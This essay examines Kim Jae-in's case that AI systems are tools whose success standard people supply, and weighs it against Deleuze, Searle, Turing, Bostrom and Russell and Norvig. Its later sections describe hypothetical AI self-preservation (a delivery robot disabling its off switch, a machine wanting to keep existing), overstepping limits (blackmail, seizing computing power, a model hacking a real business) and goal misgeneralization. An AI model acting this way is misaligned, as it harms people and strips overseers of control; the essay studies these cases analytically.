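# Kim Jae-in on artificial intelligence: his case against inflated claims of machine thought

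## Who Kim Jae-in is and how he came to write about AI

Kim Jae-in (김재인) is a South Korean philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence and the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. He is a professor at the Institute for Comparative Culture of Kyung Hee University in Seoul. English-language sources also spell his name Jae-Yin or Jaeyin. His 2017 book *인공지능의 시대, 인간을 다시 묻다* (roughly, "In the age of artificial intelligence, asking again about the human") came out a year after a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players in Seoul. He has since written about chatbots, image generators and what schools should teach. Kim regards AI systems as tools. He thinks talk of thinking machines overlooks the fact that people decide what counts as success for these systems.

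### Training and work on Deleuze

Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995) taught philosophy at the University of Paris VIII until he retired in 1987, and wrote on earlier philosophers, literature, film and painting. His most widely read books are *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) and *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), the two volumes of *Capitalism and Schizophrenia*, which he wrote with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. *Anti-Oedipus* attacks psychoanalysis for tracing desire back to the family. Deleuze and Guattari held that desire is a force that produces reality, rather than a longing for something missing.

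Kim translated both volumes into Korean. His translation of *A Thousand Plateaus* came out in June 2001 and is a thousand pages long. Librairie Coréenne, a French bookseller of Korean books, recommends it in its catalogue to readers who had met terms such as "rhizome" and "war machine" in seminars and could now look up their source. The bookseller also passes on Kim's advice to begin with whichever parts appeal and not to attempt too much at once.

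Kim received his doctorate from Seoul National University in 2013 with *들뢰즈의 비인간주의 존재론* ("Non-humanist Ontology in Deleuze"), a dissertation on *Anti-Oedipus*. An ontology is an account of what exists, and a non-humanist one does not start from human beings. Kim argues that the unconscious in Deleuze is a name for the universe as a whole, not a part of anyone's mind. On this reading, Deleuze calls the unconscious an orphan because the universe produces itself and has no parents.

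Kim's *Deleuze, Marx and Non-human Sex* (2013), published in the journal *Theory & Event*, develops this idea through Karl Marx's 1844 manuscripts. If I ask who begot me, then who begot my parents, the questions run back without end until someone proposes God as the first parent. Marx replied that the question makes no sense, because whoever asks it must imagine humanity and nature as not existing and then demand proof that they exist. Kim connects this reply to Spinoza's idea of a thing that causes itself. He argues that the universe exists, that nothing outside it made it, and that the model of parents and children does not apply to it. People still apply the model because they picture everything in human form, a habit that Kim, following Deleuze, calls anthropomorphic representation. Kim recalls that Paul Patton, the English translator of Deleuze's *Difference and Repetition*, heard him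 present the paper and recommended it for publication.

This complaint somewhat resembles one about people who see minds in software, though only loosely, since the article is about Marx, Freud and sexuality. But the early work limits what Kim can consistently say about AI. In the article, he treats human beings as results of material processes and takes from Marx the view that the human is "an ensemble of social relations". He also warns against explaining what people do only by their consciousness, intention or free will. A philosopher who accepts all this cannot easily argue that machines fail to think because they lack a soul, or because only humans have a free inner self.

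Kim also cannot rely on the word "machine" alone, because his dissertation follows Deleuze in using it for far more than technical devices. In this sense, a machine is anything that cuts into a flow and so arranges it. A stock example in *Anti-Oedipus* is a mouth at the breast, but societies and desire are machines too. Kim traces the concept in part to "The Book of the Machines", a group of chapters in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The chapters describe a treatise which argues that machines evolve much as animals do and may one day overtake humanity. It persuades the people of Erewhon to destroy their machines. Kim had therefore discussed a Victorian forecast of machine supremacy about three years before the subject filled South Korean newspapers.

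### The AlphaGo match

Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo to play Go, which Koreans call baduk. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. The networks learned first from records of games between people, then from the results of games the program played against itself. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional of the ninth dan, the highest rank, by four games to one.

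The journalist and novelist Jang Kang-myeong interviewed 30 current and former professionals and six other Go experts about what followed. According to Librairie Coréenne's description of *The future came first* (2025), his book based on the interviews, AlphaGo's play shocked the profession as much as the result. Players had expected a computer to be strong late in the game, where calculation matters most, but AlphaGo was stronger in the opening, which they had considered the creative part. Professionals then had to drop theories they had held all their lives and relearn the game from software. Lee retired three years after the match, saying that he had learned Go as an art and that this art had collapsed.

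Jang's account includes gains as well as losses. Players who had come to the game late or lacked contact with the top professionals used the programs to catch up, and jobs survived. Authority weakened, though. Fans now want a commentator to explain the program's recommended move and care less about the commentator's own opinion, and a player who improves quickly may face suspicion of cheating with AI.

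The match also raised a broader fear outside the Go world. According to a newspaper-style column carried during the COVID-19 pandemic by UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan, "we" were afraid after Lee's defeat that AI would soon rule over humans. The column recommends the humanities as the remedy. Kim Kyung-jin (2026), a lawyer and former member of the National Assembly, writes in *AI가 인간에게 던지는 10가지 질문* ("Ten questions that AI puts to humans") that he still vividly remembers the shock of watching the match and that he sensed the start of a change in civilisation. Both accounts were written years afterwards, and later events, especially ChatGPT, may have sharpened the memories. Kim Kyung-jin asks what will set humans apart if AI can analyse vast amounts of data and find complex patterns in them, which is close to the question in the title of Kim Jae-in's 2017 book.

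Jang argues from the example of Go that it is naive to call AI just a tool which each person may use or leave alone, because the values of those who refuse it will still change through the people who use it. Kim came close to the view Jang rejects in the slides for a talk in Seoul in November 2023, where he wrote that a tool is only a tool, not a subject (Kim (2023), in *철학자가 바라본 인공지능*, "Artificial intelligence as a philosopher sees it"). They disagree less than it seems, because Kim is denying that a program acts on its own account, whereas Jang's point is that individuals cannot opt out of its effects. AlphaGo reorganised the Go profession without having a career to advance or a view of Go as an art.

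### Five terms

Much of what Kim writes is about words, and five of them recur in any discussion of his work.

*Strong AI* is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, not merely behave as if it had one. The American philosopher John Searle introduced the term in 1980 to attack the idea. The result in Seoul has no direct bearing on the claim, since a program can win at Go whether or not it has a mind.

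*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often disagree first about how to define it. In his 2023 slides, Kim asks "has AGI begun?" and answers that general intelligence itself needs redefining, a job he gives jointly to philosophy, psychology (with cognitive science) and education. That is a reasonable demand, but it means he does not answer the question as most engineers would ask it.

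*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The *singularity* is a supposed point after which AI improves itself so fast that the future can no longer be foreseen. Writers often treat the two together because self-improvement is one way AI might get from human-level ability to superintelligence, but the singularity is a forecast about the pace of change rather than a level of ability. Neither definition specifies whether such a system would have a mind in the sense of strong AI.

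*Generative AI* produces text, images or other content; ChatGPT is the most familiar example. Kim's slides trace its recent history from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E in January 2021, through Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in 2022, to programs that make video and three-dimensional models from a line of text. He comments that generative AI had already begun but people had not noticed. By that account, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew public attention to a technology that already existed.

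### The books on AI

In the title of his 2017 book, Kim promises to ask again about the human, although a machine's success prompted the book. He had already framed his work on Deleuze as a question about the human. In the *Theory & Event* article, he wrote that philosophers had wrongly taken humanity as given once and for all, and he asked what "humanity" is in the present epoch, under capitalism.

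*AI 빅뱅* ("AI Big Bang") followed in 2023. It discusses generative AI and what it means for the humanities. The subtitle of Kim's talk at the Global HR Forum that November refers to the "expanded humanities", his proposal for an education that joins the humanities with mathematics, science, technology and the arts. In the slides he also explains his remark about tools. His reasoning depends on the performance standard, the measure of success by which people judge an AI system's behaviour. He develops this reasoning from a diagram in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

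In October 2024 Kim published a short book for young readers. Librairie Coréenne lists it in English as *Humans, don't be discouraged yet*, with eleven chapters in three parts, on the gaps in generative AI, what the comparison with AI reveals about humans, and what people should now study. Several chapter titles are questions a teenager might ask, such as whether robots could become the body of AI, or whether AI has knowledge but no consciousness. In one extract Kim compares AI to a pocket knife with a blade, a saw, an awl and a screwdriver, and says that the person holding it solves the problem.

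According to the publisher's description, Kim had by then studied AI for more than a decade. Publishers have an incentive to exaggerate, but if the figure is right, his interest predates AlphaGo, which would fit the pages on Butler in his dissertation.

According to the same description, the more Kim compares AI with humans, the more his pride as a human grows. This is unexpected from someone whose ontology is non-humanist, but the extracts partly explain it. Kim says that discoveries last only because ordinary people notice them, share them and teach them to the next generation, and that anyone who studies takes part in this. He bases his pride on this shared work, not on a special substance inside each person or even on genius. This treats humanity as something people do together over time, which recalls the Marxian view in the 2013 article that social relations make the human being. The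 mood is new, and may owe something to the audience, since the publisher presents the book as an answer to teenagers who wonder why they should go on studying.

Kim's more recent work moves from what AI lacks to the abilities people may lose by using it. In May 2026 he was due to lecture on a book at the Gyeonggi Provincial Library. Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Provincial Library to Host "Gyeonggi Humanities Salon" on May 12* translates the book's title as "The Deskill Generation" and gives the theme as the abilities humans are losing in the age of AI and new directions for learning and thinking.

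A month later, Kim, then 57, told the business daily Edaily that AI amplifies the abilities a person already has rather than creating them (Edaily's *AI '딸깍' 너머의 힘…스스로 생각하는 사람만 살아남는다* (2026); the headline includes the claim that only people who think for themselves will survive). He said that command of language and "muscles of thought" will be what counts. If he is right about amplification, losing skills is more serious with AI than with most tools, because AI has less to amplify when a person's abilities waste away.

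## Why Kim says machines do not think for themselves

Kim rests his main argument on the diagram in Russell and Norvig's textbook, not on a theory of consciousness. Russell and Norvig treat AI as the design of agents, which take in information about their surroundings and choose actions. Thermostats, chess programs and self-driving taxis all count as agents. Russell and Norvig ask whether an agent acts well and largely leave aside whether it thinks as people do. Kim accepts their description of how such systems work, but he draws attention to where the measure of acting well comes from.

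### The performance standard

In his 2023 slides, Kim adapts the textbook's diagram of an agent that learns. The "performance element" uses information from sensors to pick an action, and the "learning element" changes the performance element so that it picks better actions in future. The learning element relies on feedback from the "critic", which compares the agent's results with a performance standard. The textbook's version also has a "problem generator", which proposes unfamiliar actions so that the agent can learn from trying them.

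In Russell and Norvig's example, a taxi cuts left across three lanes of traffic and its microphones pick up other drivers swearing. The critic registers a bad result, the learning element forms a rule against such turns, and the taxi stops making them. But nothing in the recording marks the swearing as bad, and a taxi with a different standard could treat the same sound as applause. A chess program that detects checkmate likewise needs a standard by which checkmate is good. Russell and Norvig advise readers to think of the standard as outside the agent altogether, because the agent must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour. A taxi that could rewrite its standard might count every trip as a success and learn nothing.

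Kim lists this under the limits of AI architecture and calls it the "performance standard" problem. He supports it with a passage from the textbook's chapter on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Russell and Norvig write there that without feedback about what is good and bad, an agent has no grounds for deciding on its next move. The reward arrives mixed in with everything else the agent senses, so designers have to build in a way of recognising it. In his Korean translation, Kim adds in square brackets that they build in a criterion for telling a reward from other input.

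### From the diagram to the tool

These slides follow directly on Kim's remark that a tool is only a tool, not a subject. He does not spell out the connection there, but he explains what he means by a subject in his 2024 book for young readers. In an extract that Librairie Coréenne carries in translation, he describes a subject as a kind of control tower, which has goals and sets out to solve problems, and writes that ChatGPT still does not operate in this way. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

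1. A learning agent can get better only by the measure of some performance standard.
2. The agent cannot find the standard in what it senses, and its designers do not let it change the standard.
3. The standard therefore comes from people outside the agent.
4. A subject pursues goals of its own.
5. The agent is therefore not a subject. It is a tool of the people who supply its standard.

Kim's argument depends heavily on what it means for a goal to be a machine's "own". A chess program has goals in a weak sense, since it may work for twenty moves to trap a bishop. But trapping the bishop is only a means to checkmate, and the program will abandon the plan as soon as it finds a better one. Kim can accept that a program has any number of such intermediate goals, because it rates all of them by a standard it did not choose.

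It also doesn't matter whether anyone has written the standard down. The philosopher Jakub Mácha explains in *The Mimesis of Difference* that language models such as ChatGPT learn human preferences from people who label examples and rate the model's answers. These people still supply the standard, though it is much vaguer than a win at chess and they may disagree with one another about it.

### An illustration from Go

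A hypothetical Go position shows how a program's choice of move depends on the standard its designers set. Suppose the program calculates that move A gives an 80% chance of winning, with an expected margin of half a point, and that move B gives a 75% chance, with an expected margin of ten points. It plays A if the designers told it to maximise wins, and B if they told it to maximise the margin.

They could also combine the two aims and rate each move by this formula:

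value = chance of winning + λ × expected margin

Here λ (lambda) is the weight the designers give to a point. Move A is worth 0.80 + 0.5λ and move B is worth 0.75 + 10λ, so B is better when λ is greater than 0.05 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.005. The program should therefore play B if an extra point is worth more than about half a percentage point of winning chance. A stronger program would estimate the chances and margins more accurately, but nothing in it would determine what λ should be, or therefore which move it should prefer.

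The rules of Go, which people made, count a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo's designers adopted this standard, and the program often gave up points it did not need when it was ahead. But people also play Go for other reasons, so the rules alone don't settle which move is better. A gambler whose winnings rise with the margin has reason to prefer B, and a teacher may prefer whichever move a beginner can learn more from.

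However, a human player cannot calculate the right value of λ in this example either. If calculation never yields a standard, that limit applies to people as much as to programs. Kim therefore needs to show that people do something besides calculating.

### Setting problems and creating standards

Kim's clearest description of what people do is about painting. In another extract from the 2024 book, he writes that painters enter art history by trying something no one has done before, rather than by becoming good at what already exists. He says such work creates a new standard, and that the key to evaluating art is to recognise when this has happened. AI, in his view, finds what is already most frequent, or what meets criteria humans have set. He extends the point to politics, ideas, science and technology, where someone makes a first judgment and others take it up. Librairie Coréenne translates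 his conclusion as "The first judgment, the new judgment, is always the responsibility of humans."

The Impressionists fit this description. When they exhibited in Paris in 1874, some critics mocked their canvases as unfinished, and by the academic standard of the day the criticism was reasonable. A system trained to please those critics would have learned not to paint like Monet. Later viewers came to value the loose brushwork and judged paintings differently as a result. Only maximising a score on a fixed standard would not lead a system to start such a change, because the new work is worse by the old standard.

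Kim also writes that AI, unlike people, does not think about a problem for days and then recover from a failure, and that people have to find its errors for it. This claim is now outdated, since coding agents find and fix many of their own mistakes. But his main argument does not depend on it, because a program that repairs its own code still does so to pass a test that someone else has chosen.

The machine in the textbook's diagram includes a "problem generator," but this does not refute Kim, because it sets problems only in a modest sense. Russell and Norvig's taxi, for instance, might try its brakes on different road surfaces to find out how they behave. It does this to drive better by the existing standard, and nothing in the procedure could lead it to ask whether the city needs taxis.

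### What Kim takes from Deleuze

The publisher presents Kim's work on AI as an extension of his work on Friedrich Nietzsche and Deleuze. The closest match to Kim's argument about AI is in *Bergsonism* (1966), Deleuze's short book on the philosopher Henri Bergson, which Kim translated into Korean. There, Deleuze attacks the idea that truth and falsity concern only solutions. He traces this prejudice to the classroom, where the teacher sets the problems and the pupil has to find the answers, and says that it keeps people in a kind of slavery. For Deleuze, real freedom is the power to decide on the problems themselves. He repeats the complaint in *Difference and Repetition* (1968) and adds that thinking starts when something in the world forces it on us, not when we calmly exercise a natural talent.

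The textbook's learning agent is in much the same position as Deleuze's pupil, since someone else supplies both the exercise and the marking scheme. Deleuze claims that the pupil is not free, not that the pupil fails to think. Working out the answer to someone else's question is one of the ordinary things people mean by thinking, so if Kim's argument follows this model, it supports the conclusion that machines do not think *for themselves* better than the conclusion that they do not think at all.

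Kim's account of new standards is closer to Deleuze's *Nietzsche and Philosophy* (1962). Deleuze argues there that people judge things by their values, but that those values came from earlier evaluations. A critic should therefore not only apply existing values but also ask how they arose and what they are worth. Kim's painter creates a value in this sense, whereas his AI system only applies an existing one.

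Deleuze, however, extends this kind of creation beyond human beings. In *Bergsonism* he treats the eye as a solution that living things found to a problem posed by light. Such problems exist in nature before anyone thinks about them. A reader of Deleuze could therefore place AI on either side of Kim's line, and Mácha places it on both.

Mácha argues that language models "express" problems and calculate solutions to them, and that these calculations repeat their material in Deleuze's creative sense. Deleuze distinguished "bare" repetition, which produces the same thing again, from "clothed" repetition, in which each new version differs from the one before, as in Andy Warhol's rows of nearly identical portraits. Mácha finds clothed repetition in the way a model transforms a text step by step as it predicts the next word. But he also observes that a model needs a question or command from a user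 before it can begin. He concludes that people should regard AI artworks as human creations made with AI's help.

That is close to Kim's view of tools, but Mácha reaches it partly because a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed while people use it. He thinks a system that updated these fixed elements with every repetition would become a true "Dionysian machine", one that could create in Deleuze's full sense. On this reading, Deleuze's philosophy supports Kim's conclusion about present systems but leaves open whether future ones could create in that sense.

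### Turing, Searle and Plato

Unlike the best-known arguments about thinking machines, Kim's concerns neither behaviour nor understanding. In 1950 the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine does well if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. By Kim's criterion, success in this game would prove little. A program could convincingly imitate a person with goals because its designers had scored it on imitation, which is also a standard they set.

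The organisers of the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, which made the term "artificial intelligence" popular, wanted machines to do more than imitate people in conversation. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. *Philosophy of AI* describes this as a programme to model human cognition as computation that applies rules to symbols. If choosing what to pursue is a feature of intelligence, the conjecture covers that too, and Kim would have to explain why no one could describe it precisely enough for a machine to simulate. The performance-standard argument does not explain this, because it describes how engineers build agents and does not rule out other designs.

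Searle's argument against strong AI is about meaning. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones he receives. People outside think a native speaker is answering, but the man understands none of the characters. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding. Kim's argument could succeed even if Searle's failed, because a machine might understand every word of its instructions and still have no part in deciding their purpose.

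Searle's story also raises a problem for Kim. The man in the room follows rules he did not write, towards a result that other people chose, and he obviously thinks. The same is true of most people with jobs. Kim could answer that the man can put the rulebook down, ask what the characters are for, and leave. On this answer, the machine does not think for itself mainly because it cannot question its standard, and less because the standard came from outside.

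Turing considered an earlier version of Kim's argument. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He also suggested that engineers build a simple "child machine" and educate it with rewards and punishments. Machine learning has since vindicated him against Lovelace, because programs now find solutions that no one knew how to specify. Kim's version is harder to answer this way because it concerns who decides what counts as a solution. But Turing's teacher also supplies the child machine's standard from outside, much as parents and teachers do for children, and Turing did not think this prevented the machine from thinking.

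Kim borrows an image of control from Plato's *Phaedrus*, which compares the soul to a chariot whose driver, reason, has to manage two horses that pull in different directions. Kim puts the chariot on a slide about how to handle technology and comments that today's technology has an accelerator but no brake or steering wheel, so people need to equip it with philosophy to control its speed and direction. Plato's driver and horses belong to the same soul, but Kim treats the technology as the source of power and expects people to do the driving.

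### The objection from evolution

The textbook passage that Kim quotes could undermine his argument. Russell and Norvig end it by saying that animals seem to be hardwired to recognise pain and hunger as negative rewards, and pleasure and eating as positive ones. Humans are animals too. People don't choose to find burns unpleasant. They do so because of natural selection, since ancestors who avoided burns were more likely to survive and have children. If having a standard from outside shows that a machine does not think for itself, it seems to show the same about people.

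Kim includes the sentence about animals on his slide, then turns to the humanities without answering it. His wider account allows several answers, some better than others.

Kim could say that engineers have purposes when they give a program its standard, so the program serves them, while natural selection has no purposes and is not someone an animal could serve. This explains why a person is not a tool, but not why a machine fails to think, because we can infer little about what a machine or an animal can do with a standard from where the standard came from. Retrievers enjoy fetching dead birds partly because people bred them to, yet few would conclude that a retriever has less of a mind than a wolf.

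A better answer is that people can turn against the standards they were born with. Hunger may be a negative reward, but people fast for religious reasons, and prisoners on hunger strike have starved to death for a political cause. In the textbook's design, the agent must not alter its standard. This answer fits what Kim writes about painters and first judgments, and it only requires that people can examine a standard they already have and replace it, not that they create values from nothing.

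A defender of the objection will reply that the hunger striker is following a stronger reward, such as the approval of comrades, which people also evolved to want. That may be true in some cases. But an observer can invent a reward afterwards to explain any action, so no behaviour could count against the general theory, and it gives no evidence that a fixed standard exists. Kim cannot prove that people escape their inherited standards entirely, but he can fairly claim that hunger and pain do not dictate what people end up valuing.

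His Marxian view of the human as an ensemble of social relations suggests how people come to value other things. Evolution may have made people hungry and sociable, but people worked out the rules of Go and the standards by which loose brushwork is beautiful among themselves, over generations. An individual mostly receives such standards from outside, much as a program does, but can argue about them with others and sometimes change them. Kim therefore does not have to claim, implausibly, that everyone is as original as Monet. But this view also weakens the contrast with machines, because a machine might join in the same process. Professional Go players have already revised their idea of a good opening after studying programs. Kim could reply that the programs gave players new ways to pursue the goal they already had, winning, and that the players themselves decided to change how they played.

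The ability to revise standards therefore gives Kim a workable reply to the objection, but it requires a demanding sense of "thinking for oneself" that also excludes newborn babies and most animals, which cannot examine their standards either. The reply also makes his conclusion depend on a design choice. Russell and Norvig prevent the agent from changing the standard because it might cheat, not because an agent that could change it is impossible to build. And a philosopher who regards human beings as products of material processes has no obvious reason to think that only those processes could produce something able to question its own goals.

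## What his argument means for superintelligence

Kim's argument about standards does not rule out superintelligence, because superintelligence is a level of ability and the argument sets no limit on how able a machine can be. An agent that works to someone else's standard of success may do badly by that standard, as well as a person, or far better than anyone alive. Kim's view of superintelligence has to come mainly from what he says about general intelligence.

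### What Kim has said about AGI

In his slides for the Global HR Forum on 2 November 2023, Kim calls for philosophy, psychology and education to redefine general intelligence. He follows this with three slides headed "Omens of AGI?", and on the last he remarks that a tool is not a subject. He does not mention superintelligence, the singularity or strong AI in the text of the slides.

He has kept using the word "tool" since then, including in his June 2026 interview with Edaily. In 2024 he wrote that ChatGPT "still" does not operate as a subject, a word that, at least in translation, limits the remark to present systems.

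His demand for a new definition has some merit. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea of general intelligence in 1904 to explain why schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. That pattern among people may not hold for software. Language models have often managed hard tasks and then failed at ones a child could do. Kim does not explain in the slides what education would contribute to the definition. He may have in mind the ability to learn something new, which teachers regularly observe.

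Computer scientists already have definitions, though, and one of them causes trouble for Kim. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to measure an agent's intelligence by the reward it can expect across all the environments a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in it. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over every μ, and no computer can calculate it exactly. Every reward comes from the environment, so an agent could reach the highest possible score without choosing any goal of its own.

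If Kim counts the choice of goals as part of general intelligence, he has to reject this definition. But he would then be using the term differently from the engineers who forecast AGI, and they could accept his usage without changing their forecast.

### Impossible, distant or confused

Someone who dismisses superintelligence may mean that nobody can build it, that it is a long way off, or that the people discussing it are confused. Evidence against one of these claims need not affect the others.

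Kim thinks the discussion is confused because people ask whether AGI has arrived before they have settled what general intelligence is, and because they treat a tool as if it were a subject. He gives no forecast in the 2023 slides, so he does not claim there that such systems are distant. His remark about tools comes closest to a claim that superintelligence is impossible, but it rules out only a machine with purposes of its own, which has more to do with strong AI than with superintelligence. Even that claim is supported only by a diagram of how engineers build agents, and they might build them differently.

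A sceptic about the timing of superintelligence needs a different argument from Kim's. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats this claim as clear enough to assess, but objects that its defenders assume a rate of growth they have not supported. For example, good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and one slow step can hold up a process in which everything else has become faster. Researchers can look for evidence on both points, whereas the strength of Kim's complaint about definitions does not depend on whether AI research is speeding up or slowing down.

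Kim's complaint is fair against much popular talk, such as the fear after Lee Sedol's defeat that AI would soon rule over humans. A program can be excellent at Go without wanting to rule anyone. But the best-known philosophical argument that AI could be dangerous does not rely on inferring a desire to rule from skill.

### Danger from a goal someone else supplied

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, set out that argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to have free will. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could aim only to make paperclips. He adds that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, such as continuing to exist, keeping the final goal unchanged, and acquiring money, materials and computing power.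 If the machine is much more capable than people and its goal leaves out something they need, they may be unable to stop it.

A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates the reasoning about survival. Suppose it completes its round 90% of the time if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that its owners switch it off beforehand. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it can disable the switch, the chance rises to 90%. A robot that maximises deliveries will disable the switch unless its owners have given it a reason not to. It does not need to fear death to do this, only to pursue the goal its owners chose.

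Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes a similar point about intermediate goals. Lee Jeong-il (2026), a columnist for the South Korean news site iNews24, recounts his example in *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"* ("AI answered: 'Get rid of humans'"). In the example, people ask a system to reduce carbon dioxide, and it identifies humans as the main source and adopts their removal as a sub-goal. The system has no malice and has not chosen its own purpose.

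Kim's account of machines makes it harder for him to dismiss Bostrom's paperclip argument. A machine that could question its standard might ask why it was making paperclips and stop. The machine in Bostrom's argument has no reason to change its goal, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips.

Kim therefore cannot easily use one familiar rebuttal to Bostrom's argument. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski doubts, among other objections, that a very complex mind would have a very simple goal, since complex motives may be part of intelligence. To use this reply, Kim would have to accept that sufficiently capable machines develop motives beyond the ones people gave them.

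Russell and Norvig came to share the worry. The fourth edition of their textbook uses the term "standard model" for the practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, and they warn that people may specify the wrong one. They imagine a chess program capable of acting beyond the board, which might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power to win. Kim's slides adapt the diagram from the third edition (2010). He takes the external standard as a sign that the machine is only a tool, whereas Russell and Norvig now see that standard as a source of danger.

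Kim does not take up this argument in the slides. He does compare technology to a vehicle without a brake or steering wheel, which allows that it can go wrong, but the comparison leaves out the possibility that a machine might resist attempts to control it. Lee's column recommends checking that developers have installed a "kill switch", which may not help if the machine has a reason to disable it. Kim could fairly reply that people remain responsible because they supplied the goal, but deciding who is to blame for an accident does not show how to prevent one.

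His picture also assumes that people know which standard they have given the machine. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 6 September 2026 that casts doubt on this. According to *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, Pachocki thinks developers grow modern AI more than they design it. According to the article, he also thinks AI is no longer an obedient tool of the traditional kind, and admits that no laboratory has solved the problems of monitoring and aligning it. The site writes in a dramatic style, so "obedient tool" may be its phrase more than his.

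A machine can learn a goal that differs from the standard people supply, as a small experiment shows. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Although they had rewarded it for getting the coin, it had learned to head for the end of the level, a goal that no person had chosen and that the agent had not chosen in Kim's sense.

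### What more capable systems would show

By 2026 researchers were asking what would happen if AI took over AI research. Lee describes a paper on this question by 22 researchers, including Hinton. They warn that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", and that such rapid progress could lead to a loss of control and, in the extreme case, human extinction.

Part of that research is choosing experiments, which seems close to setting problems. Suppose researchers give a model several open-ended tasks and let it design the experiments while a separate coding agent runs them, so that the outcome depends more on the model's judgement than on its programming skill. If the model matches specialists' results using half the computing power, that counts against the claim that superintelligence is far off, because a self-improving AI would have to do this kind of work. It does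 not refute Thorstad, since efficiency on a few tasks is not the rate of progress of a whole field. It also blurs Kim's distinction between setting problems and solving them, because choosing an experiment means deciding what to ask next. But people set the tasks and made saving computing power the goal, so Kim's point about standards still holds.

Kim also wrote in 2024 that AI finds what is already most frequent, or what meets criteria humans have set. AI's work in mathematics is a test of this remark. In its article on Pachocki's essay, 观察者网 describes current systems as able to write difficult programs and overturn mathematical conjectures. One way to overturn a conjecture is to find a counterexample, a single case in which it fails.

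Computers were doing this long before language models. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched for an exception by computer and found one in 1966:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Repeating what is most frequent cannot produce a counterexample that nobody has found before, so that part of Kim's description does not cover such work. The part about human criteria fits well, because Euler posed the problem and whether the sum comes out is a very clear performance standard. The more conjectures AI systems settle, the harder it is to say that machines with superhuman ability in mathematics are far away. Settling conjectures does not show that a model can pose a question worth decades of other people's work, and it has no bearing on strong AI, since a proof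 is valid whether or not its author understands it.

Bostrom's reply is more about harm than brilliance, and a less impressive machine can illustrate it. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that the target is a simulation, but someone has mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. The model finds signs that the target is a real business, discounts them, and breaks in because that is its task.

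People assigned the task, so the case is compatible with everything Kim says about where standards come from. The model still did real harm while pursuing a goal it was given, as Bostrom's argument requires. Bostrom's larger conclusion needs much more support, since a reckless break-in during a test doesn't show that a machine could become impossible to stop. A defender of Kim might blame the faulty set-up and the false instructions, both of which people are responsible for. But the model also went ahead despite having evidence that the instructions were false, and a pocket knife can't go wrong in that way.

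### Other Korean views of machine minds

Kim Dae-sik, a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, is much more willing to attribute wants to machines. In *Will AI Also Try to Have a Unique Self?*, a column for Asia Business Daily, he considers which needs in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy an AI would share. He rules out biological needs, love and esteem, but keeps safety. He argues that an AI would want to go on existing because otherwise it could not fulfil the tasks assigned to it, which is also Bostrom's reasoning about survival.

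Kim Dae-sik then suggests that a future AI might want a self. Human thought is fast and language is slow, so people cannot fully share what is in their heads, and this may be why each has a separate "I". AI systems could share everything as soon as they connected, and would then be identical. Since they would know that individual selves are possible, he thinks they might want them most of all. This step is weaker than the one about survival. An assigned task gives a machine a reason to keep running, but he names no task that would give it a reason to be unique. Kim Jae-in could ask by what standard the machine would judge it better to have a self.

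Kim Ki-hyeon (2018), a philosopher at Seoul National University, distinguishes three features of the mind in *The Humanization of Robots and Robotization of Humans*, a keynote speech in Seoul. They are consciousness, the capacity to represent the world in beliefs and desires, and intelligence. He grants that machines can have intelligence but doubts that they can have the other two. He argues that a robot without sensitivity cannot sympathise with a victim of cruelty, and so cannot judge right from wrong. He also expects that AI will never make music that opens up a new area and deeply moves people. Kim Jae-in says something similar about painters, but he attributes the failure to a reliance on existing standards, while Kim Ki-hyeon attributes it to a lack of feeling.

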